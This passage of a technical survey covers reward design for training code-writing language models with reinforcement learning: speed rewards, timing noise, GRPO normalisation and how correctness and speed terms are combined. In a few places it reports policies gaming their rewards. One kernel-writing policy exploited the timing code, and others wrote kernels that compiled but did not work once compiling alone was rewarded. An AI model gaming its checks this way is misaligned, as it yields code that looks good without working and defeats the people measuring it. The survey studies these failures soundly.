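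The reward model is still wrong fairly often. Given one correct and one incorrect program, it scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time, and the program it scored highest in a group of rollouts was correct about 80% of the time. These figures come from the same policy and problems that supplied its training data, so they may overstate its accuracy.

Other reward models did much worse in the same role. On DeepCoder with the 8B model, training with AceCoder's reward model scored 3.8 points below training with the test reward, and training with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored 7.7 points below. On the larger mixture, training with Skywork collapsed as answers grew very long and rewards fell sharply, while AceCoder's model caused a steady decline. Adding the syntax check and the positive scores to Skywork recovered some of the loss, but better training data for the reward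 model made a larger difference.

Zhu and colleagues timed CodeScaler and CURE at choosing the best of eight finished programs. CodeScaler was about ten times as fast, taking 0.31 seconds per problem against 3.20 for CURE, which spends about two thirds of its time writing tests. For training on problems that already have tests, the fairer comparison is with running the tests alone, and CodeScaler was about 3.5 times as fast as that.

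Similar models can evaluate the tests themselves. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained one to predict whether a new test will run, whether it will cover more of the code, and whether it will catch more deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1. That may be accurate enough to choose which tests to run, but a filter that errs this often would leave many bad tests in a training set.

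## Rewards for code that runs fast

Two programs can pass every test for a task even though one takes a hundred times as long as the other. A reward based only on tests gives both the same score, so training doesn't favour the faster one. The sandbox can easily time each program while testing it, but turning that time into a useful reward is difficult.

### Why running time is harder to reward than correctness

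A program's speed matters only if the program is correct. When the task is to find the second-largest number, for example, `return 0` is faster than any correct solution. Most designs therefore count speed only when a program passes every test, so a group with no correct program gets no signal from speed, just as it gets none from a binary reward.

A program's running time is also much less stable than its test results. It changes from run to run because other programs compete for the processor, the first run loads data that is already in memory for later runs, and chips slow down when they get hot. Moving to a different machine can even change which of two programs is faster.

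Tasks also differ in how long their programs run. Saving one second is a large improvement for a program that takes two seconds but negligible for one that takes an hour.

### Scoring the same programs in different ways

Suppose a task comes with a simple *baseline* program that takes 10 seconds and an expert's program that takes 2. Let $T_b$, $T_r$ and $T_c$ be the running times of the baseline, the expert's reference program and a candidate. A designer could use the raw time $T_c$, the speedup $T_b/T_c$, a threshold such as beating the baseline, or the share of the gap between baseline and expert that the candidate closes:

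$$g = \text{clip}\left(\frac{T_b-T_c}{T_b-T_r},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

| Candidate | Raw time | Speedup | Beats baseline | Matches expert | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.1 s | 100 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Correct | 12 s | 0.83 | No | No | 0 |
| Correct | 9 s | 1.11 | Yes | No | 0.125 |
| Correct | 4 s | 2.5 | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| Correct | 2 s | 5 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Correct | 1 s | 10 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |

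The wrong program comes first or ties for first on every measure, which is why the correctness check has to come before the timing.

Raw time is hard to combine with a reward for correctness. If a correct program earns 1 plus the number of seconds it saves, speed can add 8 on this task, far more than the 1 for correctness. On a task with a 10-millisecond baseline and an 8-millisecond expert, speed can add only 0.002. When every program in a group is correct, GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing by the standard deviation. Raw time and the share of the gap then give identical advantages, as long as no candidate falls outside the range between baseline and expert. The scale matters when a group also contains failed programs, because their rewards are fixed numbers.

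Speedup has no units, so designers can compare it across tasks, but it has no upper limit and puts great weight on the fastest programs. If the original program takes 10 seconds, cutting the time to 4 seconds adds 1.5 to the speedup, while a later cut from 2 seconds to 1 adds 5. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), and reached a median speedup of 1.42 and a maximum of 120. If one GRPO group contained speedups of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 120, the first three programs would get advantages of -0.58, -0.58 and -0.57, so the update would barely distinguish a program that is 50% faster from one that is no faster. Taking the logarithm of the speedup reduces this effect because every halving of the time then adds the same amount to the reward.

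A threshold is easy to understand, but it gives the 9-second and 4-second programs the same reward, and a tiny timing error can push a program across it. The share of the gap closed is comparable across tasks and has a fixed range, but somebody has to write the expert program, and a program that beats it earns no extra credit. Small timing errors also change the score a lot when the gap is small. With a 10-second baseline and a 9.8-second expert, an error of a tenth of a second changes the score by 0.5.

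### Getting a repeatable measurement

*CUDA-L1* has the most thorough timing procedure among these systems. Li and colleagues gave each evaluation its own GPU, because sharing one made the times vary much more even when the GPU looked mostly idle. They spent 30 minutes on each candidate, running it and the original program in pairs, in random order so that neither always benefited from a warm cache. They then split the measured speedups into seven buckets, threw out the evaluation if the bucket averages varied too much, and otherwise took the median of those averages. If a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU and accepted the speedup only if the two results agreed to within 10%.

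Timing a group of 16 programs this way, at 30 minutes each, takes eight GPU-hours, so most systems use quicker, noisier measurements. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), for example, ran each program 13 times, discarded the first three runs as a warm-up and averaged the other ten.

Another option is to measure speed in a simulator instead of with a real clock. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on C++ programs with gem5, which simulates a processor and reports the same number of clock ticks each time a program is run. A correct program's reward is its speedup in ticks, so a copy of the original earns exactly 1. With a real clock, a copy would look faster than the original about half the time. However, simulators are slow and only approximate real hardware.

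A designer can also round the measurements. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026), about a small model that writes scripts for optimising GPU code, sorts running times into coarse steps before awarding a bonus. Small fluctuations can then change the reward only when a program's running time is near the edge of a step.

Input size matters as much as timing precision. A program can find the second-largest value in a list by comparing every pair of elements or by walking through the list once. On a list of four numbers, both methods take far less time than Python needs to start. On a list of 100,000, the first makes about 5 billion comparisons and the second takes 100,000 steps. Tests written to check correctness often use small inputs, so a speed reward usually needs extra tests with larger inputs.

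Even a careful measurement applies only to the hardware and inputs used. Li and colleagues trained their policy on Nvidia's A100 GPU, where the average speedup was 3.12. The same kernels averaged 3.85 on the newer H100 and 2.51 on the RTX 3090, a consumer card. The optimisations the policy learned therefore mostly carry over to other GPUs, but the size of the speedup varies.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

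Suppose a policy writes the same correct program four times, and timing noise alone gives times of 3.99, 4.00, 4.01 and 4.02 seconds. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the fastest copy gets an advantage of +1.34 and the slowest gets -1.34, as large as if the programs really differed. If the reward is the share of the gap closed on the 10-second task, RLOO's advantages range only from +0.0025 to -0.0025, so the noise has almost no effect.

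Experiments by Alibaba's Qwen team fit this account. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, measured speed by counting the processor instructions a program executes. This count is much steadier than a clock, although it misses time spent waiting for memory. If $N$ is a program's count, its performance is $C = -\log N$. The slowest correct program in a group earns 1.0 and the fastest earns

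$$S_{\max} = \min\big(2,\ 1 + C_{\text{fastest}} - C_{\text{slowest}}\big)$$

with the others spaced between them according to $C$. A program that fails a test earns 0, one without the required function earns -0.5, and an answer in the wrong format earns -1.5. No expert program is needed, because the group supplies its own comparison.

With natural logarithms, correct programs that execute 4, 2 and 1 billion instructions earn 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Two programs at 1.01 and 1.00 billion earn 1.00 and 1.01, so a trivial difference in speed barely changes the reward. When every program in a group is correct, GRPO removes this safeguard by rescaling the rewards.

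Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with RLOO. On Mercury, a benchmark of 256 LeetCode problems, GRPO reached an efficiency score of 79.2 and solved 87.5% of problems, while RLOO reached 76.0 and solved 89.9%. GRPO's efficiency rose faster, but its correctness began to fall after five to ten training episodes. The final correctness scores differ by only about six problems, so the decline during training is stronger evidence than the final scores.

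Adding inputs chosen to separate fast algorithms from slow ones raised the same model's Mercury efficiency score from 76.9 to 79.2 but lowered the share of problems it solved from 90.7% to 87.5%. The paper reports a larger benefit when training starts from the base model, but it gives identical comparison figures for both models, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Their final method first trains on pairs of programs, then applies RLOO with the speed reward. Of the pairs, 90% contrast a correct program with a wrong one and 10% contrast a fast program with a slow one. Averaged over Mercury and a second benchmark, EvalPerf, the share of problems solved rose from 77.4% to 87.6% and efficiency rose from 76.2 to 83.9. RLOO without the first phase reached 86.2% and 79.0, so the first phase mostly added speed.

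### RLPF: a ladder for failures and a gap for successes

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, combine an outcome ladder for failed programs with the share of the gap closed for correct ones. The name stands for reinforcement learning from performance feedback. Each task gives the policy the source code of a baseline program and asks for a faster replacement. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.05 & \text{if no program can be extracted} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not compile} \\ 0.05 & \text{if it does not run successfully} \\ 0.10 & \text{if it runs but gives a wrong output} \\ \max(0.15,\ g + 0.16\,b + 0.10\,e) & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

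where $b$ is 1 if the program is faster than the baseline and $e$ is 1 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. Both are 0 otherwise.

If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert takes 2, a 4-second candidate closes 6 seconds of the 8-second gap, so $g$ is 0.75. It beats the baseline but not the expert, so its reward is 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. A 2-second program gets the maximum of 1.26, a 9-second program gets 0.125 + 0.16 = 0.285, and a 12-second program gets the floor of 0.15.

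The floor puts every correct program above every wrong one, but a slow correct program gets only 0.05 more than a program with wrong output, while matching the expert adds another 1.11. Suppose a GRPO group contains a program that does not compile, one with wrong output, a correct one that takes 12 seconds and a correct one that takes 4. Their advantages are -0.80, -0.52, -0.39 and +1.71, so the update makes the slow correct program less likely. If no program in the group beats the baseline, the slow correct program has the highest reward and becomes more likely.

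The bonus for beating the baseline is small, but it lets the reward distinguish between modest speedups. Without it, programs that closed 5% and 14% of the gap would both get the floor of 0.15. With it, every program faster than the baseline earns more than 0.16, and the reward rises steadily as programs close more of the gap.

### What RLPF's experiments found

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 1,413 tasks from their benchmark PerfCodeBench, which covers C, C++, CUDA (Nvidia's language for GPU programs), Go, Java and Python. They sampled eight programs per task and trained only a small set of added weights. They ran each program once during training to save time, but used the median of three runs for the final evaluation on 306 test tasks from families that did not appear in training.

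| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least as fast as expert | Average share of gap closed | Correct programs no faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 26.5% |
| Full RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% | 15.0% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.7% | 24.7% | 16.4% |
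| RLPF without failure rungs | 39.5% | 31.1% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| RLPF without baseline bonus | 40.5% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% | 21.0% |
| RLPF without expert bonus | 39.9% | 31.1% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| RLPF with GPT-5.4's programs as the expert | 50.3% | 42.8% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 14.9% |

The last column is a share of the correct programs, while the others are shares or averages over all 306 tasks, with wrong programs counting as zero.

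Rewarding speed clearly changed which correct programs the policy wrote. Correctness-only training came within five points of RLPF on correctness, but more than a third of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline. RLPF beat the baseline's speed on 58 tasks where the correctness-only model did not, and the reverse was true on 13. The evidence that speed rewards also improve correctness is much weaker. RLPF solved 34 tasks that the correctness-only model failed, but failed 20 that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in thirteen.

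RLPF's programs ran faster than the baseline on 142 tasks, but on 27 of those the improvement was less than 5%, which timing noise could produce. On most of the other tasks they were much faster, and the median speedup across all 142 was 4.77x.

RLPF's successes are also concentrated in groups of similar tasks. Jing and colleagues list results for ten task families, each made up of variants of one problem. Those families contain 143 of the test tasks and 141 of RLPF's 167 correct programs. The other 163 tasks account for only 26 correct programs. The largest listed family has 19 tasks, so learning one trick can change as many as 19 results at once. The tasks in that family involve looking up values in sorted intervals. RLPF solved all 19 and beat the baseline on 18, but closed only about 1% of the gap on average.

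The last run in the table is useful because expert programs take a lot of effort to write. It replaced the expert's program with GPT-5.4's on each training task that GPT-5.4 solved. The resulting policy wrote code that ran nearly as fast as when it was trained with human experts' programs, but its correctness was about four points lower.

On EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark, RLPF made little difference to correctness. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, its programs from after training ran 3.9% faster on average and were faster in 57.9% of the comparisons. This gain is small compared with the results on PerfCodeBench, so much of what the model learned seems specific to tasks like PerfCodeBench's.

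### Are the failure rungs needed?

The rungs are meant to help when every program in a group fails, by giving GRPO something to rank. The evidence that they help is mixed. Removing them lowered the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 39.5%, but correctness-only training, which also has no rungs, reached 50.0%. Correctness-only training also left fewer programs that failed to compile or run (60, against 90 for RLPF), even though the lower rungs are mainly meant to reduce those failures.

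One possible explanation is that rungs help only when the reward includes speed. A speed reward can give slow correct programs a negative advantage, which weakens the push towards correctness, and the rungs might make up for that. The other ablations make this less convincing. The expert bonus affects only programs already as fast as the expert's, yet removing it lowered correctness almost as much as removing the rungs did. Removing the baseline bonus had nearly the same effect. Three such different changes seem unlikely to have each lowered correctness by 14 or 15 points for separate reasons.

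Chance could explain much of this pattern. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, all with the same random seed. The gap between the full reward and the version without rungs is 46 tasks, about as many as three of the larger families contain, so the full run may just have learned a few families that the others missed. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish that any component is necessary. A clearer test would add the rungs to correctness-only training and repeat both versions with several seeds, but the seven training runs did not include this comparison.

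Most of the gain in correctness came from fewer programs failing to compile or run. The paper gives two inconsistent counts of these failures, which fell by 135 and 133 after RLPF training, while the number of correct programs rose by 133. The prompt already contained a working program, so the untrained model's 11.1% correctness probably reflects trouble with the required format and interface more than an inability to solve the tasks. Training that rewards only correctness can also fix these problems once a few rollouts succeed.

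### Simpler and gentler speed rewards

SuperCoder's policy receives a C program and the assembly code that gcc, a standard compiler, produces at its highest optimisation setting, and tries to write faster assembly. The reward is 0 if any test fails and otherwise equals the speedup over gcc's version. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way with PPO raised the share of correct programs from 61.4% to 95.0% and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46. The average counts a wrong or slower program as 1, since a user could keep gcc's version.

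Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of -1 for code that did not compile, partial credit for passing some tests, and 1 plus a multiple of the speedup for passing all of them. This reached only 1.38, which is within the simpler reward's 95% interval of 1.34 to 1.58. The difference may be noise, but the extra terms evidently did not help much. SuperCoder needs them less than most systems do, because the policy can earn a reward of 1 by copying the assembly in its prompt. When Wei and colleagues withheld that assembly, the trained model produced no code that compiled.

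*Kevin*, a model for writing GPU kernels, uses a similar reward with a fixed amount added for correctness. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, score a kernel as

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + T_b/T_c & \text{if it is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When kernels were rewarded for compiling or running, the policy began to produce kernels that compiled but did not work. Scoring every failure 0 meant that many kernels earned nothing even though they needed only a small syntax fix. With this scoring and one attempt per task, the policy's reward stopped improving after about 50 steps.

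Their solution was to give the policy several turns and reward each attempt for what followed it. The reward for turn $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} 0.4^{\,i-t}\,S_i$$

If the first kernel in a two-turn attempt fails and the second is correct and as fast as the baseline, the second scores 1.3 and the first earns 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. If no later kernel is correct, a failed kernel earns nothing, even if it compiled and ran. A reward ladder would give it partial credit for those steps, on the assumption that they show promise.

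With 16 attempts of eight turns each, the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% for the original QwQ-32B model to 82% after multi-turn training, and the average speedup of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10. A version trained on single turns also reached 82%, but its average speedup was 0.85, so multi-turn training mainly helped speed. Baronio and colleagues note that the speedups hold only for the benchmark's input sizes and the H200 GPUs they used.

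Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, use a reward that puts much less weight on speed. The policy rewrites an existing program, and the reward is

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\tanh\left(\frac{T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{in}}}\right)$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the times before and after. The last term is 0 if the new program fails its tests. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 or -1. $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for fixing a broken program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, -0.5 for leaving a broken one broken, and -1 for breaking a working one. The same formula can use memory instead of time, or a combination of the two.

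The speed term depends on the share of running time removed, so it levels off quickly. Making a program ten times faster adds 0.21 to the reward, and making it a hundred times faster adds 0.23. This protects training from outliers but gives the policy little extra reward for finding the largest improvements.

The next table shows these rewards for the task with a 10-second baseline, assuming that Afterburner starts from the baseline and that the policy follows the required format. For the Qwen team's reward, time stands in for instruction count, and the three correct programs are the correct members of one group.

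| Reward | Wrong output | Correct, 10 s | Correct, 4 s | Correct, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder | 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Kevin, single turn | 0 | 1.30 | 2.80 | 5.30 |
| Afterburner | -0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen team | 0 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| RLPF | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 1.26 |

Afterburner adds 0.75 to the reward when code becomes correct and another 0.20 when it becomes five times faster. RLPF gives far more weight to speed, adding 0.05 for becoming correct and 1.11 for the same speedup. No experiment has compared all five rewards on the same tasks, and their published results come from different models and benchmarks.

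Du and colleagues evaluated speed by comparing each program with about 100 human solutions to the same problem, which avoids depending on one expert. After ten rounds of rewriting, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO solved 61.7% of test problems and was on average faster than 45.2% of human solutions. A version trained to imitate faster programs scored 48.7% and 26.8% on the same measures. The GRPO model also produced more solutions at both extremes of speed. After eight rounds, 8.0% of its solutions were faster than every human one and 7.3% were slower than every human one, compared with 0.7% and 0.3% for the original model.

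### Rewarding time complexity instead of time

A designer can avoid timing altogether by rewarding the algorithm's time complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small general-purpose model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin that learned to code in two phases. In the first, the reward was the fraction of tests passed. The second added a reward for time complexity:

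$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} & \text{if any test fails} \\ R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} + R_{\text{time}} & \text{if every test passes} \end{cases}$$

A separate language model estimates the program's complexity and compares it with the best known for that problem. The developers found the best known complexity by asking several strong models for solutions and having another model combine them. The first phase kept problems that the policy solved in one to five of eight attempts, and the second kept those where one to five attempts reached the target complexity. As a result, both phases have few degenerate groups.

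The correctness reward rose sharply during the first phase and only a little during the second, while the time reward rose substantially in the second. The policy therefore learned to satisfy the complexity judge without losing correctness. The developers reported neither a run with the time reward from the start nor one without it, so the value of the two phases remains untested.

A complexity reward does not depend on the machine, the input size or timing noise. It also ignores any change in speed that leaves the growth rate unchanged. RLPF made one program about 100 times faster by reducing the time that parallel threads spent waiting for each other, and a complexity judge might well score both versions the same. The judge can also be wrong about a program's complexity, whereas timing the program measures how long it actually took to run.

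### Speed rewards for GPU kernels

GPU kernels are a natural use for speed rewards because a correct but slow kernel has little value. *CUDA-L1* used 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write faster versions of operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Li and colleagues first trained their model on working kernels, including its own successful ones, without regard to speed. This gave an average speedup of 1.36 and a median of 1.09. GRPO with the speedup as reward raised these to 2.41 and 1.33. Adding earlier kernels and their speeds to the prompt raised them further, to 3.12 and 1.42. The averages depend heavily on a few kernels, and one with a speedup of 120 accounts for 0.48 of the final 3.12. The team measured these speedups after fixing its timing code, which the policy had learned to exploit.

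To limit the influence of extreme speedups, Li and colleagues subtract the mean reward, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result between -1.5 and 1.5. They chose 1.5 because a speedup of 1.5 is already significant, but that doesn't justify the limit, because the clipped value is measured in standard deviations of the reward.

Several systems from the second half of 2026 build the limit into the speed term. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for a kernel that compiles and another 1.0 if its output is correct. A correct kernel with speedup $s \geq 1$ also earns

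$$r_{\text{perf}} = \min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\big)$$

A speedup of 1.1 adds only 0.007, so timing noise around the original speed hardly matters. Doubling the speed adds 0.375, and the bonus reaches its cap at a speedup of 4. Most speedups during training stayed well below the cap, and changing it made little difference. Unlike Baronio and colleagues, the developers consider the reward for compiling important, because correct kernels are rare early in training.

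*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), which covers kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives most of its reward for correctness. A correct kernel with no speedup earns 0.90, and the reward rises to 1.30 at a target speedup. *KernelZero* (2026) withholds the speed reward from a whole group of kernels until enough of them are correct because, according to the paper, rewarding both correctness and speed from the start makes early training unstable.

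*LEAP* (2026) removes the need to choose reward values. It ranks the rollouts in a group. Each rollout's reward is its wins minus its losses against the others, divided by the number of opponents. If four kernels with speedups of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 120 were ranked by speed alone, their rewards would be -1, -0.33, 0.33 and 1. The outlier would no longer hide the differences among the rest, but a 1% difference would count as much as a tenfold one, so the timing must be precise.

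Even a well-designed reward cannot help if the policy never writes fast code. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports training with a reward of 0.1 for a kernel that compiled but failed its checks, and between 0.5 and 4.0 for a correct kernel, depending on the logarithm of its speedup. When the policy could change only launch settings, which cannot affect correctness, its choices ran 1.167 times as fast as the defaults on long inputs, but a hand-written rule found the same optimum. When the policy edited the source code, its best kernel ran at 0.183 times the speed of the baseline.

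## Combining the checks into one number

Compiling, testing and timing a program produce separate measurements, but GRPO needs a single reward. A designer can take a weighted sum of the measurements, count one of them only when a condition holds (a gate), or use an outcome ladder. All three usually give the highest reward to the same program. They differ in how they reward flawed programs, which make up most of a policy's output on hard problems.

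### Five programs under three rewards

Let $p$ be the fraction of tests a program passes and $v$ a speed score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the gap closed between a baseline and an expert. A sum with equal weights is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.5\,p + 0.5\,v$$

A gate counts the speed term only when every test passes:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p & \text{if } p < 1 \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,v & \text{if } p = 1 \end{cases}$$

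For comparison, suppose a ladder gives 0 for a crash, 0.1 for wrong output, 0.5 for a correct program, and 1 for a correct program that matches the expert's speed.

| Program | $p$ | $v$ | Sum | Gate | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, passes 40% of tests | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slow, passes 80% of tests | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Slow, correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
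| Fast, correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum ranks a fast program that fails most of its tests above a slow correct one. A fast correct program still gets the highest reward, so training would not steer a policy away from such programs if it could already write them. A policy that cannot write them gets a higher reward for programs that skip the difficult cases and finish early than for slow correct ones.

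### How much weight correctness needs

A large enough weight on correctness fixes the order. Suppose the pass rate has weight $w$, speed has weight $1-w$, and the problem has $K$ tests. The worst correct program is as slow as possible and earns $w$. The best wrong program fails one test and is as fast as possible. Every correct program outranks every wrong one when

$$w > w\,\frac{K-1}{K} + (1-w), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad w > \frac{K}{K+1}$$

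The last test is worth $w/K$, which must exceed the most that speed can add. With 4 tests, $w$ must be above 0.8. With 104 tests, the average in VeRPO's training set, it must be above 0.990, which leaves less than 0.01 for speed. If correctness is all or nothing, any $w$ above 0.5 is enough.

However many extra terms a reward has, the smallest gap between a correct and a wrong program must exceed the total that those terms can add. Sijwali and Saha's security reward breaks this rule, because a correct program that the security checker flags earns 0.60, while a harmless program that prints `hello` earns 0.76.

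With a gate, the designer doesn't need such a calculation. If the pass rate has weight $w$, a correct program earns at least $w$ and a wrong one at most $w(K-1)/K$, for any positive $w$ and any number of tests $K$. RLPF's floor of 0.15 for correct programs has the same effect. The designer must still choose how much more a fast correct program should earn than a slow one, but a poor choice cannot make a wrong program score higher than a correct one.

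### Training with each kind of reward

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 contest problems, combining the same two checks in several ways (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026). A program counted as correct if it passed the correctness tests, and as fast if its average rank on separate timing tests was in the top 30% of human solutions. The gate and the conjunction (a reward for being both correct and fast) also required that the program give no wrong answers on the timing tests.

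The table gives the reward for each kind of program, followed by results on 302 test problems. The last three columns show how often a single sample was correct, how often it was also in the fastest half of human solutions, and how often it was also in the fastest 30%.

| Reward | Wrong, slow | Wrong, fast | Correct, slow | Correct, fast | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
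| Correctness only | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Speed only | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal-weight sum | -1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Gate | -1 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Conjunction | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Training with the sum made the policy write faster programs but lowered correctness by 11 points. The gate did better than the sum on both speed and correctness. Repeated runs varied by about 1 to 2.5 points, so the sum's loss of correctness is far too large to be noise, but the difference between the gate and the conjunction could be noise.

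Because correctness is all or nothing here, equal weights make a fast wrong program tie with a slow correct one, which is exactly the limit of the weight condition. Chambon and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness in some rollouts and speed in others, but this reached only 30.3% correct and 13.6% in the fastest 30%.

One explanation for the weak results of mixing draws on *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models under a loose and a strict reward and then averaged their parameters. The averaged models fell along the same trade-off between correctness and efficiency as models trained separately with rewards between the two. On this account, adding two rewards mostly selects a point on an existing trade-off. A gate requires both qualities in the same program, and it moved past that trade-off in the experiments where mixing gave weak results.

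The conjunction rewards only programs that are both correct and fast, so a slow correct program scores the same as gibberish, yet correctness held up. This reward works only if the policy already writes some programs that are both correct and fast. Even then, 40% to 50% of groups could be degenerate at the start of training. The larger Qwen 2.5 32B lost more correctness, with 55.7% of samples correct, against 59.6% for a gate with graded speed scores and 60.0% for a correctness-only reward. It produced slightly more programs in the fastest 30% than it did with that gate, 24.2% against 21.8%.

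Chambon and colleagues also varied the weights inside the gate for the 7B model. Wrong programs always earned -1, while correct ones earned between 0 and 1, between 0.33 and 1, or between 0.5 and 1, depending on speed. Raising the minimum makes correctness count for more relative to speed, but it did not increase the share of correct programs, which went from 47.6% to 47.1% to 46.4%. The share in the fastest 30% fell from 12.7% to 10.7% to 10.4%. All three did worse on speed than the simple threshold in the table, which reached 17.8%. Sorting the scores into ten steps gave 15.5%. Chambon and colleagues think coarser scores keep some of the timing noise out of the updates.

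### Why GRPO ignores small weights

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, so giving a ladder tiny values doesn't keep its effect on training small. The next table shows RLPF's ladder in two groups, one with no correct program and one with a single correct program that earns 1.0. It compares GRPO with RLOO and with a version that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which here is just these eight programs.

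| Group | Outcome | Reward | GRPO | RLOO | Batch-wide scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | No program found | -0.05 | -1.34 | -0.10 | -0.23 |
| None correct | Does not compile | 0 | -0.45 | -0.03 | -0.08 |
| None correct | Crashes | 0.05 | +0.45 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| None correct | Wrong output | 0.10 | +1.34 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| One correct | Does not compile | 0 | -0.70 | -0.38 | -0.89 |
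| One correct | Crashes | 0.05 | -0.58 | -0.32 | -0.74 |
| One correct | Wrong output | 0.10 | -0.45 | -0.25 | -0.58 |
| One correct | Correct | 1.00 | +1.73 | +0.95 | +2.21 |

Under GRPO, the program with wrong output in the failed group gets an advantage more than three quarters as large as the correct program's, compared with about a tenth as large under the other two methods. With eight programs per group, as in RLPF's training, a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time produces no correct program in two thirds of its groups.

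Shrinking the ladder further does not help. When every program in a group fails, multiplying the ladder's values by a constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, as rescaling did for RLTF's pass-rate term. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents whose training collapsed under a dense shaping reward, proves a version of this result. The advantages change only when the values are so small that their spread is comparable to the small constant in GRPO's denominator.

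If all the programs reach the same rung, the ladder no longer affects their advantages, and whatever else still varies determines them entirely, however small it is. Suppose four programs all print wrong output and earn 0.10, and one of them loses 0.01 for poor style. Its advantage is -1.73 and the other three get +0.58. The update then depends only on style, although the style penalty is a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer.

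With a single binary reward, the division is less of a problem. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with large groups then maximises

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{P}$$

where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer. This rises whenever $P$ does, so the division changes how much each problem counts but not what the policy should do on it. With several reward terms, it also changes how much each term counts, depending on which programs happen to be in the group.

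Noise makes this worse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that grows as the variance of a problem's rewards shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results with a noisy learned reward and made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one. A ladder's values are exact, but GRPO still enlarges differences between them that may have little to do with solving the problem.

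Chambon and colleagues centre their rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a single timing fluctuation cannot dominate a problem. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the size of each update to the problem, which the batch-wide version in the table does not do.

### Why the right order is not enough

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a sum that satisfies the weight condition and still fails. Their policy writes its reasoning before the program, and a learned model scores that reasoning between 0 and 1. To train the scorer, they had a larger model write reasoning for each problem, then produce improved and deliberately damaged versions, and they trained the scorer to rate the better version higher. On 219 hand-checked pairs, it rated the better reasoning higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

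Fan and colleagues compared three ways to use this score. In each, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for an answer in the right format, $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if every test passes, $R_{\text{reason}}$ is the reasoning score, and $p$ is the fraction of tests passed.

- Direct addition: $R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + R_{\text{reason}}$
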